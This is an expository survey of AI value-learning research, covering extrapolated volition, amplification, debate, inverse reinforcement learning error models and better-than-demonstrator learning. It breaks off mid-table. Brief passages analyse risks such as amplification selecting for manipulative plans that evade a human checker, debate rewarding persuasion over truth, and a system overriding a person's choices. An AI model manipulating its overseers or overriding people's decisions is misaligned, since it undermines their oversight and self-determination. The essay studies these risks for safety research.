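The player who discovers creatures living in a computer game doesn't know whether it's all right to switch the game off. In the first stage, the player might ask for a year away from work, conversations with biologists and philosophers, and no contact with the company that sells the game. In the second, the system predicts 1,000 such years. If the player ends 970 of them convinced that the creatures matter, the system has a fairly clear answer that the player might not have reached by gut feeling today.

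Shah replied that the proposal amounts to an error model that treats everything people do as possibly mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought it was better than most error models and said it could work. But the model could also be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, when they might be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

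Dai agreed and added that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. He said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely. If he knew how, he might well let it, and save himself the trouble and risk of working out his values alone. Shah accepted that the error model was therefore wrong and that the system wouldn't find Dai's true utility function, but he thought it might still find one close enough to give a great future.

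How close it gets depends on the kind of mistake the person makes in the first stage. Suppose the woman who keeps taking £50 today instead of £60 tomorrow asks to think about money by herself. If she reasons well alone, the second stage will produce a better account of her values than her spending does. But if she talks herself into things when nobody is there to disagree, every predicted life will contain that fault, and the system will treat their agreement as a sign of success.

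A system could try to correct the first stage as well. *New year, new research agenda post* sketches one way to do this, taking Yudkowsky's wording as its target and rejecting the average of present-day judgements. The system builds many different models that predict a person's behaviour, each with a different account of what the person values, and scores them by a set of starting rules. It then uses the best-scoring models to infer how the person wants to be modelled. A smoker's behaviour is easy to predict if we assume they want cigarettes, but the smoker may want to be understood as having an addiction. The system adjusts its rules slightly to fit how the person wants to be modelled, then repeats the process.

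This requires less of the designer than listing every human mistake, but the starting rules still matter. The post leaves several problems open, including which judgements about biases and "true" preferences to start with. A smoker who resents being called an addict would move the rules in the opposite direction.

People could also do the reflecting themselves, in the real world, while AI systems keep things stable. *New year, new research agenda post* doesn't object to this "long reflection" in principle but finds it circular. For an AI to keep the world stable in the meantime, either it must already be aligned or some group of people must control something extremely powerful while everyone else hopes it goes well.

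### Amplification and debate

Researchers have also looked for ways to get something like the result of long reflection from people who have only an afternoon. Christiano's proposal, *amplification*, works in rounds:

1. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a simple AI model, by giving them parts of each question and combining their answers.
2. Designers train a new model to give quickly the answers that the person and the copies together gave slowly. This step is called *distillation*.
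3. The person works with copies of the new model, and the designers repeat the process.

When considering the hospital's new organ, the person might ask one copy why the committee used to favour whoever gained the most years, another what a 250-year life would do to a family, and a third whether earlier patients regretted similar operations. Each copy of a later model stands in for a whole team like this, so the amount of thought behind an answer grows fast. If every question takes an hour and produces five smaller ones, ten levels of smaller questions add up to about 12 million hours, or 1,400 years.

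Yet nobody in this process thinks for longer than an hour. That might be enough to design a survey, but some people change their moral outlook only after living with a question for years, and it isn't clear that combining hour-long pieces of thinking can produce the same change.

In *debate*, two models give different answers to a question and argue in front of a human judge, who decides which is right. Designers train the models to win, and hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If one model makes an argument with a thousand steps and one step is false, the judge doesn't have to check them all, because the other model can improve its chance of winning by pointing out the false one. The judge hears strong objections to both answers, like those a person might think of after long reflection.

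But the training rewards whatever persuades the judge. That may usually be the truth when the question is factual, though on a moral question both arguments may be free of errors. One might rest on the intuition that longer lives are better, and the other on the intuition that everyone deserves a turn. If the judge shares both intuitions, the winner is whichever model makes its intuition feel stronger at the time.

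#### Armstrong's objections

Supporters of amplification hope that if one model is aligned with what people want, the next will be too. Armstrong replies that a system is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is harmless so long as it can only filter, but that gives us little reason to think a system that can also send messages would be harmless. Each round of amplification gives the model harder tasks and more options, so good behaviour in one round is weak evidence about the next.

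He also doubts that people can safely break moral questions into parts. Suppose a copy is assigned to drive someone to an important meeting and a pigeon is in the road. Whether to brake depends on how much the meeting matters and whether the bird is common or the last male of its species. To decide well, the copy needs either the full context, in which case the person hasn't really divided the work, or instructions that cover every trade-off it might face.

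The person in the middle depends on the copies for summaries and predictions. Armstrong points out that one can manipulate people using only true statements. Since human preferences are partly contradictory and partly undefined, any way of summarising a hard choice may shift what the person wants. If their preferences for honesty and kindness conflict, for example, they might choose whichever one the summary mentioned first.

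Manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. Armstrong imagines a person who asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan the person likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce such plans quickly. Suppose that 10% of plans succeed by manipulating the person and that each round doubles the odds in favour of such plans. After five rounds, 78% of plans are manipulative. If the person starts looking for manipulative plans and rejecting them, the same process favours plans that look innocent.

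Armstrong's most tentative objection is that solving all these problems would make amplification unnecessary, because designers who knew how to identify human preferences could build them into a system directly. But he allows that a moderately amplified person, after perhaps ten rounds, might be better than he is at working out how to do that.

Dai replied that the article Armstrong mainly relied on left out an idea central to Christiano's proposal. Christiano wants each model to be helpful and corrigible rather than to pursue its own utility function. He hopes that models can learn this attitude more easily than they can learn human values, and that small errors in learning it will do less harm. Dai added that this hope could be illusory, just as learning values once seemed easier than it does now. Christiano had several worries about relying on this attitude, but he didn't see why contradictory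 human values should be a problem for it.

A commenter who had been working on related experiments conceded that having a person in charge of each round guarantees nothing, but thought the great advantage of amplification is that people can read the pieces. If something goes wrong, they can search the tree of questions for the cause, and they can check the moral questions especially carefully. The commenter also saw nothing unusual in Armstrong's more modest use, in which amplified people help solve the remaining problems.

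The pigeon example is a problem for part of this answer. A reader who searches the tree for moral questions will notice "Should we give one patient 200 more years?" but may skip "What is the fastest route to the meeting?", which is the question that leads to the pigeon. Inspection works best when the question makes the moral part of a task obvious, as it usually does when a hospital or a legislature asks for advice.

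### When the order of arguments matters

All of these proposals assume that reflection has a definite outcome. Yudkowsky noted in 2004 that versions of Fred with slightly different histories would probably design different AIs. An early critic of his proposal added that a person's mood when they first hear an argument might affect which later arguments they trust.

The order of the arguments doesn't matter if each has a fixed weight. Suppose the player starts out thinking the creatures' suffering is as likely to matter as not. Argument A, that the creatures learn to avoid injury much as animals do, triples the odds that it matters. Argument B, that a program, like a film, can imitate pain without anyone feeling it, halves them. The odds end up at 3 to 2, a probability of 60%, whichever argument the player hears first.

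But the argument the player accepts first may change how much weight they give the other. After accepting A, they may think that B assumes its conclusion. If they accept B first, they may see the creatures' behaviour as more imitation.

| | Effect of A | Effect of B | Final probability that the suffering matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, either order | Triples the odds | Halves the odds | 60% |
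| A first, then B dismissed | Triples the odds | None | 75% |
| B first, then A dismissed | None | Halves the odds | 33% |

A player who acts on whichever view seems likelier will keep the game running in one case and switch it off in the other. Both versions of the player have heard the same arguments and settled on a view, and further reflection won't help if each now has an answer to the other's argument.

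Ten arguments can be presented in more than 3.6 million different orders. A system could still predict what people would conclude under a few thousand of those orders and check how often the conclusions agree, so it could at least find that an answer depends on the order. People disagree about what the system should do when it finds this.

Yudkowsky would have the system act only where the extrapolation converges, and otherwise leave options open. In the player's case that might mean saving the game and waiting, though the player doesn't know whether saving is harmless to the creatures. Critics of extrapolated volition answer that it may converge on hardly anything. In one exchange, a defender invited such a critic to prove the point by sending over all the money in the critic's bank account. The critic declined, saying that wanting to keep the money was a present, unreflective preference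 and not evidence of what an idealised self would want.

The critic is right that a present preference isn't an endpoint of reflection. But the order in which people hear arguments is unlikely to leave them indifferent to hunger, pain or the deaths of their children, and a system that confined itself to such matters could do a great deal of good. It would be less useful to Ann and Ben, who agree about the prisoner and the millionaire but disagree about what makes a good life.

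Another response is to accept any of several endpoints. Yudkowsky was content with this as long as each would be a nice place to live. He remarked that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the course of history. A later defender suggested imagining many reasonable procedures for reflection and picking one at random. The result might depend heavily on which one was picked, but it would probably be far better than a world full of paperclips.

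That is a good answer for anyone worried about catastrophe, but a weaker one to the critique of copying human judgement, according to which systems should make *better* decisions than experts. If half the procedures would have the committee give the new organ to one patient and the other half would have it give the organ to two others, neither choice is an error by the standard of reflection, so a system can't improve on the committee by making the other choice.

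A commenter under *What is ambitious value learning?* hoped that the endpoints of reflection would at least cluster. He thought that, as long as nobody put harmful pressure on him, the order in which he heard new arguments would very rarely make something he now considered very important completely unimportant to him. He acknowledged that the more firmly a procedure protects what he cares about today, the less room it leaves for him to discover that he was wrong. Someone in 1800 who was equally confident about the natural place of women would have wanted the same protection.

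Others would limit how far the extrapolation goes. One suggestion compares reflection to walking down into a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows at the bottom. People who start in different places head the same way at first but end in different hollows. On this view, a system should extrapolate only while the routes still run the same way, perhaps to somebody twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long. That would still allow many ordinary improvements, including most of those close to people's current judgements. How soon the routes separate is an empirical matter and probably varies between questions.

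### Learning to do philosophy

A system needs a criterion for which changes of mind count before it can extrapolate what people would judge after reflection. Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, and gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that somehow hacks the viewer's brain. Most cases are less obvious. A moving novel about slavery might give its readers new understanding or just strong feelings, and even a perfect prediction of their later opinions wouldn't show which.

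Dai asked under *Future directions for ambitious value learning* whether a system could watch people try to solve philosophical problems and learn to do it better than they do. He also asked whether a system could treat the values it learns as *interim* ones, held by people who are still working out what they really want, so that it wouldn't become too attached to those values. He thought the usual model of a person as a utility function plus mistakes might stretch to cover this, but he wanted something more natural. Shah leaned towards giving up the idea of a system that maximises an explicit utility function.

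A system can surpass its teachers at Go by playing millions of games and seeing who wins. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof. Philosophy has no comparable test. The obvious substitute is the record of how philosophers have changed their minds, since a system could learn from it which kinds of argument tend to gain lasting acceptance. It might then find such arguments faster than people do and notice contradictions they had missed. But some views last because they are convenient, and others fade because their defenders retire. A system trained only on that record would become very good at predicting what philosophers will believe in fifty years, but its predictions would be better philosophy only if philosophers' views are improving.

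*New year, new research agenda post* is nonetheless fairly hopeful about the philosophical problems in value learning. It argues that researchers understand them much better than they did ten years earlier, and that AI designers, unlike philosophers, can change the question when it isn't helping. If nobody can say what a person's true values are, a designer can aim for something less ambitious that still leads to good results. Dai's player has less room to change the question, because somebody eventually has to decide whether to switch off the game.

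## Whether human mistakes can be told apart from human values

Christiano argued that a system can do better than its teachers only if it can tell their mistakes from their values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved that behaviour alone can't reveal the difference. They also showed that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same facts.

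### Four explanations of the same choices

Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

A system that knows π completely still has to work backwards to p and R, and any pair that produces π fits the evidence.

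The woman faces the choice between taking £50 and waiting for £60 twice. A month ahead she plans to wait, but on the day she takes the £50. Three much stranger explanations fit her behaviour just as well as the one most people would give, which is that she wants the £60 and gives in to temptation.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a system serving those wants would pick a month ahead | What it would pick on the day |
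|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | The £60, both times | Picks what she wants from a distance, but gives in on the day | £60 | £60 |
| Fully rational | Whatever she does scores 1, and the alternative scores 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | £60 | £50 |
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every action scores 0 | Follows a fixed habit and ignores the scores | Either | Either |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Whatever she does scores −1, and the alternative scores 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | £50 | £60 |

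Mindermann and Armstrong call the three strange pairs "degenerate". Anyone can construct them for any person, because they only restate what the person does. The indifferent planner ignores the reward function, so it produces the same behaviour whether she loves money, hates money or wants to fill the world with paperclips. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function.

Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how bad this could be. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1 and a system has to choose between two actions on her behalf. Whichever action it picks could be worth −1 while the other is worth 1, a loss of 2 points. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected loss may still be 1. In general, whatever the system does, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which its expected loss is at least half the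 worst possible loss.

Researchers already knew that several reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. When a person acts optimally, watching them in many different environments helps narrow down which reward function they have. This doesn't help if the person may be making mistakes, because an indifferent planner, which acts the same way whatever its reward function, can have a separate habit for each environment.

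### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Mindermann and Armstrong measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One might expect the tempted explanation to be short and the degenerate ones to be long, since they have to include everything the woman would ever do. But any correct explanation has to include that too:

1. Given any planner and reward function that fit, a program can produce her policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy.
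2. Given her policy, a program can produce each degenerate pair with a few more instructions. For the fully rational pair, they are "score 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for the rest, then take the highest score".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore only a few instructions longer than the shortest possible explanation.

Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long, and a degenerate pair takes 200 bits more. The explanation that she was tempted can't be much shorter than a million bits, so simplicity gives it no real advantage.

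Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a correct account of a person's values and mistakes is probably longer than a description of her policy. The account has to record which of her choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was, and her policy doesn't contain that information. In *anchoring*, a well-known bias, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of someone's mistakes would have to give its size in each case. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another found that people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

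A common way to favour simple explanations is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If describing the judgements about her mistakes took 1,000 bits, the tempted explanation would start out 2⁸⁰⁰ times less likely than a degenerate one.

The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined "sensible". But Mindermann and Armstrong prove that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward in the tempted explanation and change the planner so that it reverses the signs back before it chooses. The two changes cancel out, so the woman's behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few instructions longer.

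The proofs assume a reasonable programming language. A language with a single symbol for the explanation that the person was tempted would make that explanation the simplest, but the language's designer would already have to know that it was the right one.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong show that also counting running time need not penalise the fully rational pair, because a planner able to read the reward function's program can avoid consulting the policy once for every available action. Looking for the simplest reward function or the simplest planner separately doesn't help either, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the fully rational pair has a very simple planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such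 as one that treats a woman as indifferent on weekdays and fully rational at weekends.

### What people assume about one another

People often agree when they explain each other's behaviour. From this, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they couldn't have learned just by observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. They see "no reason for despair", and hope that a system with a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

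In the woman's case, it might be enough to assume that people make better decisions about money in advance than when the cash is in front of them. But designers would need to know where that assumption applies. If someone agrees to a parachute jump a month ahead and refuses at the door of the plane, the refusal may be the better guide to what they want.

Looking at how a person reasons might also help. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker player whose three kings and two tens can lose only if her opponent holds the other two tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. Two aims that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that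 he has the better hand.

If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she based her decision on the cards or on his manner. But the observer would have to trust that a variable called "cards" stood for the cards, and a brain has no such labels.

Language models can learn normative assumptions from human writing, much of which explains why people acted as they did. If you describe the woman's choices to a current model, it will very likely mention temptation. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model has learned from people's explanations as well as their actions. In practice, these learned assumptions make the degenerate explanations much less of a problem.

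But a model that has learned how people usually explain behaviour will also miss the biases that people miss. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and people are poor at noticing their own. A model trained only on texts written before anyone had described anchoring would probably take each inflated price as a sign of how much the buyer wanted the chocolate.

The distinction between mistakes and values also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a system shows people manipulative adverts and they buy the products. The system could conclude that they wanted the products, or that the adverts overrode what they wanted. Mindermann and Armstrong show that either conclusion can fit everything people do. They also warn that if a system is sure the woman wants £60 but sees her repeatedly take £50, it can serve that want best by taking the decision away from her. Their framework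 has no concept of self-determination that would give the system a reason to hold back.

### The usual error model

In practice, researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually pick an error model and hope that it is close enough. The most common is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to any number of actions:

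P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b)), with the sum taken over every available action b

Q(a) is the value of action a, including whatever it leads to later, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. When β is 0, the person chooses at random.

This model treats mistakes as random slips. With two options and β = 1, someone picks an option that is one point worse 27% of the time, but does so six times in a row only about 0.04% of the time. A system that observes six such choices in a row will tend to infer that the option wasn't worse, or that the person chooses almost at random. It can't infer that the person keeps making the same mistake, because the model doesn't include that possibility.

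The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans use a simulated procrastinator called Alice to show what can go wrong. She has nine days to finish a task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which loses her 1 point, or relax, which loses her nothing. Finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

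Steinhardt and Evans compare two models for inferring R from Alice's choices. The "optimal" model assumes that she is rational apart from random slips, which occur at an unknown rate. The "possibly discounting" model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, again at an unknown rate. After six days, the optimal model assigns a very high probability to Alice caring less about the task than about avoiding the work. When she finishes it on the last day, the model's estimate of R ends up barely higher than it started, because the model now treats her choices on all nine days as mostly random. The possibly discounting model never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

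Hyperbolic discounting explains her behaviour because work feels less unpleasant when it is further away. If her k were 0.25, like that of the woman with the £50, work that rates 1 point for unpleasantness today would rate only 0.8 if she left it until tomorrow. So each morning she would put the paper off until the next day, however much she cared about it, until no days were left. A helpful assistant that relied on the optimal model might have taken the paper off her to-do list on day six.

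The model that predicts a person's behavior most accurately can still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right about 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the real goal but gets two days wrong is right about only 98, so training for accuracy would favor the false model.

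Steinhardt and Evans accept that the true model might perform best if models also had to predict details, such as which books the person studies. But they point out that in language research, models that treated text as a simple chain of words had predicted the next word better than models built on trees, even though linguists have good reason to think that sentences have a tree-like structure.

A system can also be wrong about what the person knows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink. If the system assumes they knew the café was closed, it will infer they wanted a walk.

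### Fitting known biases and learning unknown ones

Alice's case suggests adding known biases to the error model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already done this. Their method, as Mindermann and Armstrong describe it, uses Bayesian inference to infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Other researchers have built models of people who dislike risk, or who misunderstand the effects of their actions.

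This works only if the right bias is on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still finishes late because they underestimated the work. A system that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

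Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. Because of the impossibility theorem, they still had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, but this wasn't enough, because a system could still conclude that a perfectly rational person was doing their best to get the worst outcome. So they tried two versions of the method, each with a further assumption. One starts with some tasks in which the system already knows what the person wants. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal.

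They used simulated people who moved around a grid in which some squares had positive rewards and others negative ones. A move sometimes sent the person sideways by accident. Some of these people discounted hyperbolically, and could get stuck at a small reward on the way to a larger one. Others planned only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or too cautious about where a move would take them. The version with known rewards had two steps:

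1. Train a neural network to predict a person's moves from the map and the known rewards, so that the network learns how the person plans, including any biases.
2. On a new map, leave the network unchanged and adjust the guessed rewards until the network predicts the moves that the person made.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than the exact algorithm it replaced, and Shah and colleagues report that this loss of accuracy "dwarfed" the gain. In both versions, an exact planner with a slightly wrong error model would have worked better. They recommend a compromise that combines learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

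Much of that loss may reflect the neural networks available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as networks did. The assumptions are a more lasting problem. The researchers acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Using tasks with known rewards also requires someone to know what the person wants in those tasks. This is easy if the person is looking for the way out of a building, but if they are choosing between £50 and £60, what they want is what the system was supposed to find out.

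### How accurate an error model has to be

No model of human error will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct one can lead to inferred values that are far from correct. They also found a condition under which a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values.

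Their negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any error model and any set of observations, they can construct a person whose behaviour the model describes almost perfectly, but whose reward function it gets badly wrong. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a number θ describes their taste. A low θ means they prefer low numbers. The person behaves just as the model predicts, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval.

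Suppose this interval surrounds 0.9. If it is narrow enough, the model is still almost perfect overall. But when the person picks 0.9, the system infers that they like high numbers, although the choice is actually strong evidence that they like low ones. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's odd behaviour has to coincide exactly with what the system observed.

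Their positive result requires a condition called *log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as that reward rises further. If a bigger reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even bigger one won't bring them back to vanilla. When this condition holds,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

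The error in the human model measures how much worse the model predicts the person's choices than a perfect model would, and c is how strongly the condition holds. If the model's error is 0.01 and c is 2, the squared error in the reward is at most 0.01. If c is 0.02, the limit is 1, which is uninformative for a reward parameter between 0 and 1.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases, but these can be very loose. Suppose a person can choose among five actions, with rewards of at most 1. They multiply a reward's value by 0.89 for each step of delay, while the model uses 0.90. The formula then limits the model's error only to below about 9. Guessing at random among the five actions would give an error of at most 1.6, so in this case the limit is not useful and the experiments matter more.

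In one set of experiments, simulated people moved through a grid containing lava, and 30% of their moves went in the wrong direction. They could stop at a goal or at another square worth 1 point, and the system had to infer how much they valued reaching the goal. Some underestimated the risk of a wrong move, while others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the system's model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred value.

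Hong and colleagues then had the system infer where players were trying to land in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They recorded 10 people playing and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues brought their model of the players' errors closer to how people really played, the inferred landing place became more accurate, with no sign that a small inaccuracy in the model could cause a huge error in the result.

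These results are encouraging for tasks in which designers already know roughly what people want. In each experiment, the system had to find only one number. The researchers had specified everything else, including that the players wanted to land safely, so the system never had to consider whether a player wanted to crash. The players' mistakes also came from misunderstanding physics, whereas the woman with the £50 knows exactly what she will get from each choice.

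Hong and colleagues also cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) that a person's irrationality can even help a system learn their values, if the system knows what kind of irrationality it is. A perfectly rational Alice would write her paper on the first day whether it was worth 2 points to her or 20, so her start day would not show how much she valued it. If procrastinators start sooner on the things they care about more, a procrastinator's start day would.

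#### Errors that no amount of accuracy makes safe

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions by comparing their numbers, although two reward functions can have similar numbers and lead to very different behaviour. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. On their own scale, two reward functions are close if a system that optimises one scores nearly as high as possible on the other. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated.

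Some of their results are reassuring. If a system assumes Boltzmann rationality and only needs to find the best policy, it doesn't matter exactly how people make mistakes, provided that in every situation they are more likely to take the best action than any other, and sometimes take each of the others. But Alice usually relaxes when she should work, and the woman usually takes the £50 on the day, so neither meets this condition. If the system also needs to rank all the other policies correctly, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value of β. A system that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any error.

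Their most worrying result is about how people value the future. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.89 for each step of delay. A reward function might add 890 points for entering a café and subtract 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. When the person enters, the later loss counts as 890 points, so it cancels the gain. Their behaviour therefore can't show whether these points are part of what they want. But a system that assumes 0.90 counts the later loss as 900 points and calculates a net loss of 10 points per visit. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, it would calculate a net loss of 10,000 points per visit, and avoiding cafés might outweigh everything else the person cares about.

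Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error of this kind can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one. The same is true of errors about what the person's actions lead to. Both results cover all three standard error models, and Skalse and Abate expect them to apply to most new ones.

This result can be reconciled with Hong and colleagues' finding that a slightly wrong discount rate did little harm. Their system inferred only how much the person valued one goal, so it could never infer a hidden penalty for leaving a café. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including many that no human has. The damage a wrong error model can do therefore depends on how much the designers already know about what people want. They may know almost everything about this in a video game, but they know much less about human values in general, so it is harder to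 justify ruling out strange reward functions.

The worst cases may be rare even then. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in a person's observed behaviour can cause large errors, but they note that the proof relies on reward functions under which hardly anything matters to the person. They consider such reward functions unlikely. In an appendix, they report preliminary results suggesting that much of their analysis still holds if designers restrict the reward functions a system may consider. They haven't yet extended the analysis to error models that include hyperbolic discounting or a dislike of risk, which would fit real people better. They advise testing learned reward functions carefully and combining them with other sources of information.

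Work from 2025 doesn't remove the basic difficulty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a model that is too limited to fit people's behaviour from one that is wrong about how they choose. In the second case, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's. A designer who used such a model for Alice would have a precise but possibly wrong estimate of how much she cares about her paper, and might have no reason to doubt it.

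*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds another unknown, the agent's beliefs about how the world works, which makes it even harder to say exactly why an agent acted as it did. But the paper addresses the more modest question of what the agent might do next, given everything its past behaviour leaves uncertain, and it can give guarantees for some specific kinds of new situation. An observer may not need to know whether Alice values her paper at 5 points or 50 to predict that she won't pay someone to delete it.

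## When a learner can do better than the people it learned from

A learner can do better than its teachers without a complete account of their mistakes. Programs have done this in video games and chess, and researchers have worked out some of the conditions that make it possible. Games often meet these conditions, but values may not, because people make many of the same mistakes and nobody has an independent score to check a moral judgement against.

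### How much room the teacher leaves

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition that guarantees improvement. They consider a system that learns a reward function from demonstrations and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. The system is certain to do better than its teacher, by the reward function the teacher was really pursuing, if

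best possible score − teacher's score > policy error + 2e / (1 − γ)

A score is the total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. The largest error in the learned reward in any situation is e. Some features, such as grass, affect the reward, and the system's policy may encounter each of them more or less often than the best policy does. The policy error is the largest of these differences in frequency.

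The last term allows for the worst case, in which the system underrates the best policy by e and overrates its own by e at every step. Each error, discounted and summed over all future steps, comes to e / (1 − γ), so the two together come to 2e / (1 − γ).

If e is 0.01, the last term is 0.2 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when γ is 0.99, so the same error counts ten times as much when later rewards get more weight. But if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total also grows tenfold, from 10 to 100, so the last term is 2% of that total in both cases.

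Suppose γ is 0.99, the best policy scores 100, and the system finds the best policy for the true reward, so that the policy error is zero. A teacher who scores 60 leaves a gap of 40, far more than the 2 points required, but a teacher who scores 99 leaves a gap of only 1, so the condition fails. The system might still beat the second teacher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The guarantee is hardest to obtain when the teacher is already nearly optimal. This makes it less useful for beating the best available experts, unless they are also far from optimal, as human Go players turned out to be.

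Because e is the largest error anywhere, a single bad mistake can remove the guarantee. If the learned reward is exact except in one situation, where it is wrong by 0.5, the last term at γ = 0.99 is 100, and no teacher can fall short by more than that. The reward function for the robot that drove through lava had this kind of fault, since it was right about grass but left out lava. To apply the theorem to values, a designer would need to know how large the learned reward's error could be in situations nobody has faced and how far human decisions fall short of the best ones, and nobody knows how to measure either.

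More recent theory offers a more modest guarantee. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the teacher. It makes no assumption about how the teacher chooses between good answers, and assumes only that the true reward function is on a known list. The number of examples the method needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a million candidates require about twice as many examples as a thousand. The paper also shows that the usual approach, which fits a policy that makes the teacher's answers as probable as possible, can fail in this setting. The limited guarantee fits Christiano's argument, since a method with no model of the teacher's mistakes has no general way to guarantee more.

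### Learning from worse examples

Brown and colleagues point out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may find a reward function that gives the same score to a slightly clumsy attempt and to a disaster, because the teacher did neither. A ranking that puts the clumsy attempt above the disaster supplies the missing information and rules out the reward function that gives every outcome zero.

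In an idealised case, each random comparison halves the range of reward functions that remain possible, so seven comparisons would remove about 99% of the original range. In practice, nobody can draw such comparisons at random, because that would require access to the true reward function, but the calculation shows how much information a ranking can hold.

An earlier method, T-REX, relied on somebody to rank the demonstrations from worst to best. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes how it fits a reward function that gives better demonstrations higher totals, using the same exponential formula as preference learning. An agent trained on that reward function often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. T-REX could even learn from watching a beginner improve, by treating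 later attempts as better than earlier ones. A system that learned values this way might continue the trend that led to votes for women, but it would also treat any moral decline as progress.

D-REX, the newer method, produces its own ranking:

1. Train a policy to imitate the teacher.
2. Make worse versions of that policy by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the resulting behaviour by how much noise went into it, with the least noisy at the top.
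4. Fit a reward function to the ranking, and train a new agent to score well on it.

Whatever happens more often as the noise increases is probably bad, whatever happens less often is probably good, and whatever happens equally often probably doesn't matter. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the learned reward function gave a large penalty when the submarine was about to hit an enemy.

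Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The teachers were partly trained programs, not people. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, including these four:

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
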